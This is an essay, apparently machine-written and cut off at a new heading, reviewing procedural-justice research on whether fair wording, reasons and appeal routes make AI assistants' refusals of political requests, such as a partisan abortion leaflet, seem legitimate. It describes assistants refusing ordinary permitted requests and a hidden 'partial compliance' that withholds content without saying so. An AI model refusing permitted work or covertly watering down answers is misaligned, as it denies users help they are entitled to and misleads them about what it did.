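# Whether fair procedure in AI refusals builds legitimacy across political groups

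## Refusals, fair procedure and legitimacy

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude sometimes refuse all or part of a request, either openly or by leaving things out. Few people object when the request concerns a bomb or a fraud, but a refusal on a subject that divides people by party or religion can look like taking sides. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as carrying moral judgments, unlike technical failures.

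Political and social subjects come up often enough to matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample, about 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer version of Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

Psychologists who study courts, police forces and workplaces have long argued that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair. It is much less clear whether this holds when an AI refuses a request, especially among people who already distrust the company that built it.

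### One leaflet, four refusals

Suppose a state is about to vote on abortion. Dana wants abortion to stay legal, and Joel wants the state to ban it. Each asks the same assistant for a one-page leaflet to persuade the neighbors, and the requests differ only in the side they take. The assistant may decline both, or write one and decline the other. Either way, it can word the refusal in very different ways.

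| Wording | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." |
| With a reason | "I can't write this leaflet. I don't write campaign material about abortion for either side, because voters should hear these arguments from people." |
| With an alternative | "I can't write this leaflet, but I can summarize the main arguments in the abortion debate so that you can write your own." |
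| With an appeal route | "I can't write this leaflet. If you think that's a mistake, tell me what it is for and I'll reconsider, or ask the company to review the decision." |

The user ends up without a leaflet in all four cases. An appeal route is any way to have a refusal reconsidered, either in the conversation or by the company.

SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts for testing when models refuse, includes a similar request for a tweet in favor of legal abortion, which *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reproduces as an example. An assistant might well write both leaflets, though. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic also lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, restrict what the assistant will do, so a school or an employer could offer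 a version that turns both Dana and Joel away.

The second wording in the table also requires a choice about which kind of reason to give. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by whether they give no justification or cite a lack of ability, a company policy, or the wrongness of the request. "I'm not able to write leaflets" places responsibility for the refusal on the assistant, and "my guidelines don't allow this" places it on the company. "It would be harmful to spread this message" places it on Joel and also passes judgment on his cause. The paper also distinguishes between offering an alternative and delivering it in the same response. The third wording in the table only offers one.

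*SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI rule that called for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. Such a refusal is close to the bare version. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, and dropped most of the rules on style, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

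Researchers who compare reactions to refusals need a fixed set of responses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use five, three of which they adapted from earlier work. With Joel's leaflet as the request, they look like this:

- Direct refusal: the assistant declines in a few words and does not elaborate.
- Refusal with explanation: it declines and says why.
- Redirection: it declines the leaflet itself and offers related material, such as a history of abortion law.
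- Partial compliance: it gives general information and withholds the specifics without saying that it declines. Joel gets some loose paragraphs about how people on both sides feel, and no sign that the assistant held anything back.
- Full compliance: it writes the leaflet.

Zheng and colleagues count anything short of full compliance as a refusal. They asked people to rate the responses on measures such as satisfaction, frustration and transparency, but not on legitimacy. None of the five response types includes a way to appeal.

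Partial compliance is unusual among refusals because the user may never learn that there was a decision, and cannot argue with it without knowing about it. (Li and colleagues use the same phrase more innocently, for a response that delivers a recognizable part of the task.) Anthropic's document rules out this hidden kind of partial compliance for Claude. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping, and the document lists a watered-down answer with no explanation among the faults to avoid.

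### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural fairness concerns how someone makes and communicates a decision, not what they decide. A rule against abortion leaflets could be silly and still be applied to Dana and Joel through a fair procedure.

Fair procedure has old roots in law. *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020) lists the main principles: like cases should be treated alike, every litigant should be able to state and defend their case, and nobody should judge their own cause. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds the right to challenge a judgment, which some legal systems limit. Psychologists took up the same ideas and asked what makes a procedure seem fair to the people who go through it. The best-known is Tom Tyler. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) draws on Tyler's work for four elements of fair procedure: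 voice, neutrality, respect and explanation.

Voice is the chance to state one's case to the decision maker, before or after the decision. Joel has voice if he can tell the assistant that his church will print the leaflet under its own name, and the assistant takes this into account. Anthropic's document allows a user's unverified reasons to change what Claude is willing to do, except where a short list of absolute prohibitions applies, such as the one against serious help with weapons of mass destruction.

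Neutrality means applying the same rule in the same way whichever side a request favors. An assistant is neutral if it writes leaflets for both sides or for neither. Cases are harder when the same rule affects the sides unevenly. If a rule forbids disputed medical claims and more of one side's leaflets contain them, the assistant can apply the rule identically to everybody and still turn down that side more often. The assistant is neutral by this definition, but that will not satisfy a user who thinks the company chose the rule to target his side.

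Respect concerns how the decision maker treats the person. A refusal that implies bad motives or lectures the person is disrespectful even when the decision is correct. An assistant can decline to help with Joel's leaflet while making clear that it takes him for an ordinary citizen with an ordinary purpose. Anthropic asks roughly this of Claude when a request is nearly always benign.

Explanation means giving reasons that the affected person can follow and assess. If Joel is told "My guidelines don't allow this", he learns that a rule exists but not what it is for. Abiri suggests stable published principles, short plain-language reasons where the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to get a "second look" at a decision, as substitutes for a full account of every output, which may be impossible for systems of this kind. OpenAI accepts at least part of this. Its *Inside our approach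 to the Model Spec* (2026) says one reason to publish its rules is that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does.

### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision maker is entitled to decide and that its decisions deserve acceptance. Abiri, following the political theorist David Beetham, holds that it depends entirely on whether the people subject to a power regard it as rightful. He separates this from performance. A system can be accurate, safe and useful while the people who live with it deny that its makers had any right to set its rules.

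Legitimacy is easy to confuse with trust, satisfaction and obedience. Trust is an expectation that the assistant will be honest and competent. Joel may trust it completely with his tax return and still think that a software company has no right to decide which leaflets he can have. Satisfaction is a feeling about the response, and it can be misleading. A user who doesn't notice that the assistant complied only partly may be content, though he has formed no view about its decision to withhold the rest. Obedience is behavior. Joel may drop the request because he is tired, or reword it until the assistant complies, and an observer can't infer much from either about whether he thinks the refusal was rightful.

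Outcome favorability is how closely a decision matches what the person wanted. If the assistant writes Dana's leaflet, she may call the decision fair just because she got what she wanted.

Surveys of users can show whether they see an assistant as legitimate, but not whether it deserves to be seen that way. Anthropic's stated aim includes both, since it wants its assistant to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy" by users of every political leaning. Suppose the assistant writes Dana's leaflet and declines Joel's, but politely tells Joel that it declines such leaflets for both sides. Joel may accept this, and the courteous explanation will then have given the refusal a perceived legitimacy that it does not deserve. Now suppose the assistant declines both leaflets under the same rule, but Joel is certain that Dana got hers. The procedure is then fair, but Joel does not see it as fair.

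What a refusal must do to deserve acceptance depends on the standard applied. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) separates three: how a decision distributes benefits and costs, whether people could know the criteria and object, and who set the system's objectives. This is one author's conceptual scheme, with no data behind it, but the third standard is useful because politeness in a conversation cannot satisfy it. Joel could get a respectful hearing and a clear reason, and still ask who gave the company the authority to set those objectives.

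### How an assistant differs from a judge

Most of what psychologists know about procedural fairness comes from settings where the authority is a person who holds a recognized office. An AI assistant differs from such a person in at least four ways, and the effects of these differences do not all go in the same direction.

A judge applies law that a legislature or earlier courts made, whereas an AI developer sets the rule itself. OpenAI, for example, writes its own Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, a broad group of its staff approves them, and the public can send comments. Abiri argues that companies can improve their procedures and still lack authorization from any political community, and that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." The same company also writes the rule, trains the model that applies it, and handles any complaint, which is hard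 to reconcile with the principle that nobody should judge their own cause.

Not everyone thinks a company needs public authorization. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out an argument from US law that if a social media platform expresses itself when it bans certain speech, as the Supreme Court has suggested, then an AI company arguably does so when it limits its chatbot. On that view, Joel is like a man whose article a newspaper has turned down. He may resent it, but the newspaper never claimed to govern him. The same work grants that people can reasonably deny that moderation rules express anything. The dispute affects what a fair procedure could achieve, since a user who sees the assistant as a publisher with opinions will not expect it to be neutral.

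Joel asks the assistant for his leaflet in private, whereas a trial usually has two parties, who can contest each other's evidence, and often an audience. The people the leaflet might offend or mislead are absent, and the assistant typically cannot check what Joel tells it, so it can give him only a limited hearing by a court's standards.

Joel can open a rival product in a minute, whereas a driver stopped by the police cannot ask for a different police force. Anthropic counts on this option and wants Claude always to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can "seek assistance elsewhere." Being able to leave lowers the stakes of any one refusal. It also changes why perceived legitimacy matters, because the company does not need Joel's obedience as a court does. It needs him to keep using the product and not call for regulation. Abiri reports that social media companies came to face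 both dangers, with users leaving and calling for regulation. The option to leave is less useful if the rival has a similar rule, or if Joel's employer chose the assistant for him.

A user never sees how the assistant treats other people, which is probably the most awkward difference for the theory, because neutrality is a property of many decisions taken together. Anthropic tells Claude to imagine a thousand people sending the same message and to treat its responses as "more like policies than individual choices." The company can see patterns across conversations, but Joel sees only his own. In a court he could read other judgments or hire a lawyer who had. Here he can take the assistant's word that it treats both sides alike, or rely on matched-pair tests, in which researchers send an assistant two requests that differ only in political side and compare the responses, as in Anthropic's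 *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. If he trusts neither, he can only go by what he already believed about the company.

### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of whether fair procedure can win acceptance for an assistant's refusals across political and religious groups.

There are three views on whether fair procedure can build legitimacy for AI refusals across political groups. The first is that it can, because people accept more refusals, including those they dislike, when they get a hearing, even-handed treatment and a reason. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (2019) had already applied this idea to the moderation of online platforms. The second is that the outcome matters more, so someone who asks for a leaflet will judge the procedure mostly by whether he got it. The third is that fair procedure fails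 where companies need it most, among people who already expected bias and people who hold a moral conviction about abortion, meaning they see it as a matter of fundamental right and wrong and would not accept the wrong answer from any procedure.

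## The case that fair treatment wins acceptance

People who think fair procedure can win acceptance for a refusal rely on research that began with trial procedures. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker compared two kinds of trial. In an adversary trial, as in the United States, each side presents its own case. In an inquisitorial trial, as in much of continental Europe, an official does most of the investigating. Diamond and Zeisel's review of their 1975 book describes a series of laboratory experiments on how the two procedures perform and how people perceive them.

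In some of this work, American students imagined various conflicts and several ways of settling them. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students couldn't simply pick the system they knew. According to MacCoun's (2005) review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a strong majority considered the adversary procedure the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though there was some dissent. Researchers were interested in perceptions partly for political reasons. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, argue that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how the participants see them.

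### Control and standing

Thibaut and Walker explained the preference in terms of two kinds of control. Decision control is power over the outcome, and process control is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision maker hears. Two people who bargain keep both. Litigants in an adversary trial give up decision control but still present their own case, and people who submit to an inquisitor give up both. When someone else will decide, presenting your own case is the best way left to protect your interests.

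On this account, people can accept a decision that goes against them because they had a real chance to influence it, and because they expect a procedure that hears both sides to reach fair results. Suppose Joel explains that his church will print the abortion leaflet under its own name, and the assistant still declines. He should accept this more readily than an immediate refusal, if his explanation could have changed the answer. If the rule allows no exceptions, he has no reason to value being heard.

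In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the group-value model, which they later extended into a general account of authority. As Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) explain it, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they judge their status in a group by how its important representatives treat them. They consider whether the authority means well, weighs the facts without bias, and treats them with the dignity due to a full member. Smith et al. (1998) describe this as a search for information about oneself.

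Joel then loses the leaflet either way, but he loses his place in the community only if the refusal is contemptuous. Members who feel secure in their standing have reason to go along with the group's authorities even when a decision hurts them. On this account, the hearing matters even if it could never have changed the answer, because it shows that someone thought Joel worth listening to.

Fair treatment has a practical appeal. Tyler et al. (2000) point out in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* that authorities can seldom give every party to a dispute what it wants, but they can treat every party decently. An AI company that has to turn down Dana, Joel or both is in the same position.

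Other researchers added to the list of what makes a procedure fair. *Organizational Justice*, a survey of research on workplaces, credits Gerald Leventhal with rules that include consistency, accuracy and correctability, which covers appeals. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, add explanation and respect, which are also on Abiri's list.

### Speaking after the decision

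To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter needs to give people a voice that cannot affect the outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had 179 students work on a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled on the goal, some gave it only afterwards, when it could not change the goal, and some never gave it.

The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who never spoke. Speaking too late still helped, so control can't be the only reason voice matters. Standing probably isn't the only reason either, since the timing made such a difference. The students' sense of control accounted for some of the benefit of voice, but not all. The researchers also varied what the students knew about the task, and found that relevant information raised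 fairness ratings while irrelevant information did not.

This suggests that an assistant should ask Joel what the leaflet is for before refusing, though even a chance to object afterwards might help. However, a student's work goal is very different from abortion. Nobody in the experiment was defending a cause, and the students dealt with a person rather than an AI. They also rated fairness, and thinking a goal was set fairly falls short of believing that the experimenter was entitled to set it. Users may also come to resent being invited to object if their repeated objections never change anything.

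Giving a reason seems to help independently of voice. Bies and Shapiro (1988) found that a chance to speak and a justification for the decision each made a procedure seem fairer. Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'* also treats the effect of a justification as independent of voice, and examines whether it matters that the decision maker seems sincere. On these findings, Joel should respond better to the refusal that gives him a reason than to the bare one, even if the assistant never asks him anything.

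### People with something to lose

Real litigants have far more at stake than students, and many also seem to care about procedure. MacCoun describes a New Jersey program of the 1980s that tried to save money by sending small car-accident claims to arbitration. Litigants could reject the result and go to trial. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because people who would otherwise have settled took the hearing instead. In surveys they said telling their side of the story mattered more than winning or keeping costs down.

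People may say such things to look like good sports, so behavior is better evidence. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants in federal courts in nine states, who also had to go through arbitration but were free to refuse the award. Their decisions to accept or refuse were more closely tied to how fair they thought the procedure was (standardized coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). This is probably the best evidence for the position in Joel's case, since he too can walk away and try elsewhere.

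Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. Acceptance of the outcome was associated mainly with trust in the authority's motives (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32), and much less with the fairness of the outcome (0.09). All three were only weakly associated with a direct measure of compliance (0.06 to 0.12). Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of punishment can also make people comply. An AI assistant cannot punish anyone, so acceptance is the more relevant measure.

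Causation could still run the other way, since a person who already respects the courts may rate his treatment as fair for that reason. The political scientist James Gibson argued in 1989 that legitimacy produces perceptions of fairness, and he and Tyler disagreed over the same survey data for years. MacCoun largely sides with Tyler but thinks causation almost surely runs in both directions.

In *Organizing consent*, Grimes (2006) tried to settle the direction of causation by surveying the same people twice. The Swedish Rail Administration was rebuilding a line through seven communities on the west coast, and many residents objected to the route. About 1,200 of them answered questionnaires in 2000 and 2002. They said whether the agency listened to local people, informed them well and showed consideration for the community, and how satisfied they were with their own influence on the plans.

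Residents who thought better of the agency's conduct in 2000 trusted it more in 2002, even after Grimes controlled for their earlier trust. On scales from zero to six, each extra point of perceived fair conduct went with 0.12 more trust two years later. The reverse effect, of earlier trust on later perceptions of fairness, was larger, at 0.19. Residents' satisfaction with their own influence had very little effect on trust. This fits poorly with the control account and better with Lind and Tyler's, since residents seem to have cared more about whether the agency listened than about whether they got their way.

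The results on accepting the route were weaker. Once Grimes allowed for what residents expected to gain or lose, the two fairness measures together explained only about two percentage points more of the variation in their acceptance. Grimes measured acceptance by asking whether residents were for or against the planned route, which is closer to agreement than to acceptance of a decision one dislikes. Kaina (2008), in *Legitimacy, trust and procedural fairness*, also objects to the half of the study on trust, because trust in an institution is not the same as its legitimacy.

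Most of the residents had never met a railway official. Among those who hadn't, the agency's conduct still affected trust but no longer reliably affected acceptance of the route. A company whose software declines requests for leaflets will also rarely meet its users.

### Fairness in writing

Joel has only the text of an assistant's refusal to judge, without a face or voice. In *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, Robinson and Evans (2025) tested whether fairness comes across in writing, using two subjects that split Americans along cultural lines. In the first experiment, 861 people watched a police car run a fleeing driver off the road, which left him paralyzed. In the second, 1,785 people watched an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. The police later shut down the protest.

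Everyone then read a news story about the court's ruling, with an excerpt from the opinion. Robinson and Evans randomly varied which side won and how the judge argued. In the fair version, the judge called the case difficult, said that both sides had good arguments, restated the loser's argument as a good point, admitted that the winner had exaggerated, and mentioned deliberating for a long time. In the one-sided version, the judge called the right answer obvious and dismissed the loser's account as wrong. Readers rated how fair the judge was and how much they supported courts in general, which was the measure of legitimacy.

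Fair reasoning raised ratings of the judge's fairness by about 5% in the police case and 3% in the abortion case, while agreement with the ruling raised them by 20% and 33%. Agreement also affected legitimacy in both experiments, but fair reasoning had no detectable effect on it in either. In the abortion case, fair reasoning affected perceived fairness only when the city won against the protesters.

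This is a poor result for the position. Readers gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions checking whether they had noticed the judge's style. When Robinson and Evans kept only the readers who had noticed, the effect on fairness grew, but there was still none on legitimacy. One excerpt may not be enough to change general support for courts, but agreement with the ruling did change it. The comparison also favored the theory, because it set a fair opinion against a dismissive one. The benefit might have been even smaller against a neutral opinion.

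The best defense is that the readers were bystanders. None of them had spoken to the judge, so the opinion could offer them only secondhand voice, and no judge had treated any of them well or badly. Joel is the person being refused, and he can reply. But he is more like these readers than like a driver at a traffic stop, since he too reads a few sentences about an issue he may consider part of who he is.

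### An AI interviewer and a lost vote

The closest test involving AI concerns voting. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines what leads people on the losing side to accept a result, which political scientists call losers' consent. The researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The votes were simulated, and the researchers had fixed the results in advance so that every participant lost.

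Half the participants had earlier spent about 45 minutes in a voice interview with an AI about their lives and their opinions on the policies. Separately, half saw a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. This produced four groups, one of which got neither the interview nor the display.

The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation. It did not significantly raise their trust in the process, their willingness to comply with the decisions, or their understanding of how the decisions were made. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding by 0.77. It also seemed to make people more willing to comply, though that effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The gain in trust was smaller for participants who had also done the interview. Fulay and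 colleagues suggest that those people had invested more in the process and so reacted more negatively to the loss.

Software can apparently make people feel heard, but in this experiment feeling heard did not lead them to accept the result. Seeing something of how other people had reached their views helped more. This suggests that an assistant is unlikely to win Joel's acceptance by only asking him a sympathetic question, and might do somewhat better if it could show him how it treats people like Dana.

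The study also illustrates a danger, because the researchers fixed the result first and then chose which profiles to show so that average support in the display matched it. People trusted the process more after seeing this selected evidence. MacCoun warns that people's preference for fair procedure leaves them open to this kind of manipulation, and a company could raise Joel's trust as easily with a misleading display as with an honest one. Robinson and Evans take some comfort from their own weak results, which suggest that fair-sounding language alone will not placate people who think a decision is wrong.

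### Joel's refusal, step by step

The theory can work on Joel only if he is heard first. An assistant can hear him out, and is probably more patient than most judges. It can ask what the leaflet is for, restate his argument in terms he would accept, and let his answer affect what it does. It could fit all the features of the fair judicial opinion into a short paragraph about Joel's own case, which Robinson and Evans could not do for their readers.

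Giving a reason is just as easy, provided the reason is true. If the assistant says it declines leaflets for both sides, the explanation is useful only if it does. A user who catches it writing Dana's leaflet will trust its explanations less.

Joel's freedom to leave does not seem to remove the effect. The litigants who could reject an arbitration award still responded to how fair the procedure was. In another experiment, 119 students went through staged conflicts and thought a procedure fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the decision was binding.

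Neutrality carries over less well, since Joel cannot see how the assistant treats Dana. The remaining step, which Lind and Tyler care about most, is that Joel has to take the assistant's manner as a sign of where he stands with people whose opinion he values.

### Whether software can convey standing

It is easy to make software courteous but harder for it to give people a sense of standing, because that depends on who the speaker represents. A judge speaks for the state where Joel is a citizen, and a manager speaks for the firm that employs him. The assistant speaks for a company whose product he pays for or uses for free, and customers do not usually look to a software firm to learn whether they are full members of a group.

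If the theory is right, this should weaken the effect. MacCoun lists studies in which fair treatment mattered more when people identified strongly with the group, when they felt included in it, and when the authority belonged to their group, although he cites one paper that complicates the last finding. If Joel sees the company as a group of people unlike him, he may learn little from its politeness about his standing in any group he cares about.

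Joel could reasonably take the assistant's courtesy as a sign of how the company regards its users, even though the courtesy is automatic. The company chose to train its product to treat every user as a decent person. People still notice whether court clerks and flight attendants, who also follow a script, are polite. The assistant's courtesy might mean less to Joel than a judge's careful listening, because he knows the judge could have cut him short, while an assistant that is polite to everyone reveals nothing about him in particular.

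The results from the AI interviewer do not settle the question. Participants felt more heard, but they had also agreed to let other participants listen to their recordings, so they may have felt heard by the people they expected to listen later. Joel has no such audience when he argues with an assistant about a leaflet, unless he believes someone at the company will read what he wrote.

Software may lower a person's sense of standing more easily than raise it. If an assistant tells Joel that his message would be harmful to spread, he can feel insulted even if he has no loyalty to the company. He can take the remark as a sign of what educated people in the technology business think of churches like his. A considerate refusal has no meaning as vivid as that, and he may notice only that he wasn't insulted. Robinson and Evans allow that the small benefit of fair reasoning in their own results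 may similarly have come from readers' dislike of the dismissive judge.

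## The case that the outcome matters more

A simpler explanation for Joel's resentment is that he wanted a leaflet and didn't get one. If so, the assistant gains little by hearing him out or giving him a reason.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) make a similar case about government policy in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They accept that people care about fair procedures, but doubt that a democratic government can win much acceptance for a difficult decision by improving how it decides. They also think earlier researchers overlooked this because few had tested the whole sequence from procedure to acceptance. In 2009 they reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted a decision.

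The other studies relied on people's opinions of a procedure, and an authority does not control those opinions. A company that has its assistant ask Joel what the leaflet is for can't make him think the question was fair.

### Four links

Esaiasson and colleagues connect procedure, outcome and acceptance through four links, which they label with letters:

- A is the effect of the actual procedure on how fair people think it was.
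- B is the effect of this perceived fairness on their willingness to accept the decision.
- C is the effect of outcome favorability on perceived fairness, since people who get what they want tend to think better of the procedure.
- D is the direct effect of outcome favorability on acceptance, whatever people think of the procedure.

The procedure can change people's acceptance only by changing how fair they think it is, so its total effect is its effect on perceived fairness (A) times the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance (B), or A × B. The outcome affects acceptance directly (D) and also through its effect on perceived fairness (C), so its total effect is D + C × B.

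People can favor an outcome for unselfish reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues give the example of people who oppose a congestion tax because it hurts poor drivers. Joel wants his leaflet because he thinks abortion is wrong, and getting it is still a favorable outcome for him.

The numbers in this example are invented, and every scale runs from 0 to 100. Suppose that hearing Joel out raises his rating of the procedure's fairness by 30 points, and that each point of perceived fairness adds 0.4 points to his acceptance, for a total of 12. Suppose also that getting the leaflet raises perceived fairness by 25 points, which adds 10 points of acceptance, and adds another 35 directly, for a total of 45. If Joel's acceptance of an abrupt refusal is 20, it is 32 if the assistant hears him out before refusing and 65 if it writes the leaflet without any courtesy.

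In this example, the hearing changes perceived fairness by only 30 points out of 100, and the leaflet changes it by almost as much. A researcher who surveyed people like Joel without knowing this could easily conclude that fairness matters more than the outcome, because people who think the procedure completely fair are 40 points more accepting than people who think it completely unfair, while the direct effect of the outcome is only 35 points.

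The surveys of American litigants and of Californians have the same problem. They measured link B but could not show how much acceptance a court would gain by changing what it does.

### The Swedish experiments

Esaiasson and colleagues estimated all four links in 27 experiments in Sweden. Eighteen used imaginary scenarios. Participants said, for example, whether they wanted their municipality to ban religious symbols in schools, and then read who had made the decision and what it was. The other nine gave high school classes real money, about $290 on average, which each class had to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers varied how the class made this decision. In all the experiments, participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision and comply with it.

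In one scenario experiment, 312 adults learned either that a local referendum had decided on the ban or that expert officials had. The results happen to be close to the invented numbers.

| | Invented example | Swedish adults |
|---|---|---|
| A: procedure on perceived fairness | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| B: perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| C: outcome on perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.20 |
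| D: outcome on acceptance, directly | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Total effect of procedure | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Total effect of outcome | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A referendum is about the strongest procedural measure a government has, and it still had only a quarter of the effect of the outcome. (The Swedish total for procedure includes a tiny direct effect on acceptance, which the researchers allowed for as a check.)

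The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, and the procedure had one in seven of them. The simple average of these effects is about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as large, which understates most of their results. Perceived fairness was associated with acceptance in all 27 experiments, but the outcome influenced perceived fairness in 25 of them.

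Two of the school experiments tested the effect of voice, meaning a chance to discuss a decision before it was made. When an expert made the decision, students who had this chance thought the process was fairer but were hardly more willing to accept the result. When the class voted, discussion beforehand didn't even make the process seem fairer, perhaps because the vote already gave everyone a say.

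Neutrality mattered more than any other procedure, though less than the outcome. In another school experiment, the experimenter sometimes took the side that had lost the vote and made the class vote again. Students accepted the decision more readily when the experimenter stayed out of it (an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for getting the outcome they wanted). If this carries over to AI, an assistant might lose more acceptance by openly favoring one side than it could gain by listening.

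The school experiments also suggest that imaginary scenarios exaggerate the importance of the outcome. The effect of the outcome was above 0.5 when students only imagined choosing between charity and a party, but it averaged about 0.2 in the classes that had real money. Those students had also discussed the choice for about twenty minutes and had to go on seeing each other. However, the procedure mattered no more in these classes than in the scenarios.

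Most of the participants were teenagers, so the researchers ran a 28th experiment with 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes. It concerned a local ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. People thought a referendum was fairer than a decision by local politicians, but they were not detectably more willing to accept its result (an effect of 0.02, compared with 0.42 for the outcome).

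Link B is the least certain part of the model. Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe that a procedure was fair, so causation could run the other way here too. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is probably more complicated than they assumed. The total effects are more certain because the researchers randomly assigned the procedures, and the outcomes in the scenarios did not depend on what participants wanted.

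### Moderators and algorithms

Studies of social media have had similar results. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep posts. The posts raised questions of hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, and members of an earlier group had disagreed strongly about nearly all of them. Each participant judged four decisions, one said to come from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of users. The researchers had actually chosen each decision at random.

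Participants rated each process on five questions, such as whether it could be impartial and whether it should have the authority to decide, which were combined into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who fully agreed with a decision than among those who fully disagreed. The largest difference between processes was 1.8 points, between the expert panel and the algorithm. One of the five questions was about satisfaction with how the decision was handled, which probably inflated the effect of the outcome, but the other four gave consistent results.

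About half the participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, yet a third picked it as the least trustworthy. Many who distrusted it thought it lacked human understanding. So even if an AI company persuades Joel that its assistant has no political agenda, he may not trust it to judge his leaflet.

Facebook has to keep a post or remove it, so it will disappoint one side, but an assistant can write a leaflet each for Dana and Joel. If outcomes matter most, the obvious way for an assistant to gain acceptance is to refuse less often, although Joel may dislike Dana's leaflet as much as he likes his own.

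The same pattern appears outside the West. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. In both countries, agreement with the decision raised perceived legitimacy most consistently. Who made the decision and whether users could contest it made little difference on their own. When an algorithm made the decision and users could contest it, legitimacy was highest if they agreed with the decision but dropped significantly if they disagreed. This suggests that a chance to object may not reconcile people to a refusal.

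These participants were judging what happened to posts, and many had no personal stake. In a German experiment by Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), described in *AI Resource Allocation*, 929 people imagined waiting for an AI to allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots or kindergarten places. They entered their preferences and then learned whether they had got what they wanted. Before learning the outcome, some saw no explanation of how the AI decides, some read a short summary of the factors it considers, and some got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

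People who got the decision they wanted rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer on a five-point scale, although the procedure was the same for everyone. This is an example of link C in decisions by an AI. Their acceptance of the decision was also 0.69 points higher. The explanations had no overall effect on fairness, trust or acceptance, and didn't help more when the outcome was bad. The analysis found evidence against an effect, rather than merely failing to find one.

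This result is weaker evidence against giving reasons than it seems. The explanations described how the AI made decisions in general, not why people had missed out on the garden plot they wanted. If the assistant tells Joel that voters should hear arguments about abortion from people, it gives him the kind of reason that Esch and colleagues left out. They didn't test the effect of voice either, since everyone entered preferences and nobody could object afterwards. Participants also knew they wouldn't really lose anything.

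In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Martin and Waldman tested safeguards that companies and lawmakers often propose. In nine surveys, each with several hundred Americans, participants read short descriptions of decisions by a company's computer program, such as whether to hire an applicant or remove a user's video, and rated the legitimacy of each decision from -100 to 100. In the survey that added only the result to the description, a bad result for the person concerned lowered the rating by 44 points.

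Another survey, by Martin and Waldman, varied both the result and the safeguards. A bad result lowered legitimacy ratings by 27 points. An annual outside audit scored three points better than a simple notice that a program had made the decision. Human oversight scored about the same as the notice, and an impact assessment, in which the company studies its system's effects, scored about five points worse. Martin and Waldman conclude that notices and impact assessments don't increase perceived legitimacy and may reduce it.

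The right to appeal to a review board was the exception. It raised the average rating of bad results from -4 to 18, while good results averaged 33 even without it. The right to appeal therefore closed more than half of the gap, but not all of it.

Martin and Waldman's surveys also contain the best evidence against putting the outcome first. In some descriptions, the program had partly based its decision on the person's race. This lowered ratings by about 40 points, compared with 15 to 17 for a bad result in the same surveys. Even decisions that benefited the person averaged -34 when race had played a part, and an appeal helped only slightly. The grounds for a decision are part of the procedure, so participants minded this procedural failing more than a bad outcome. They might react similarly to an assistant that declined Joel's leaflet because he is religious, though Martin and Waldman did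 not test religion or politics.

### When one person is turned down

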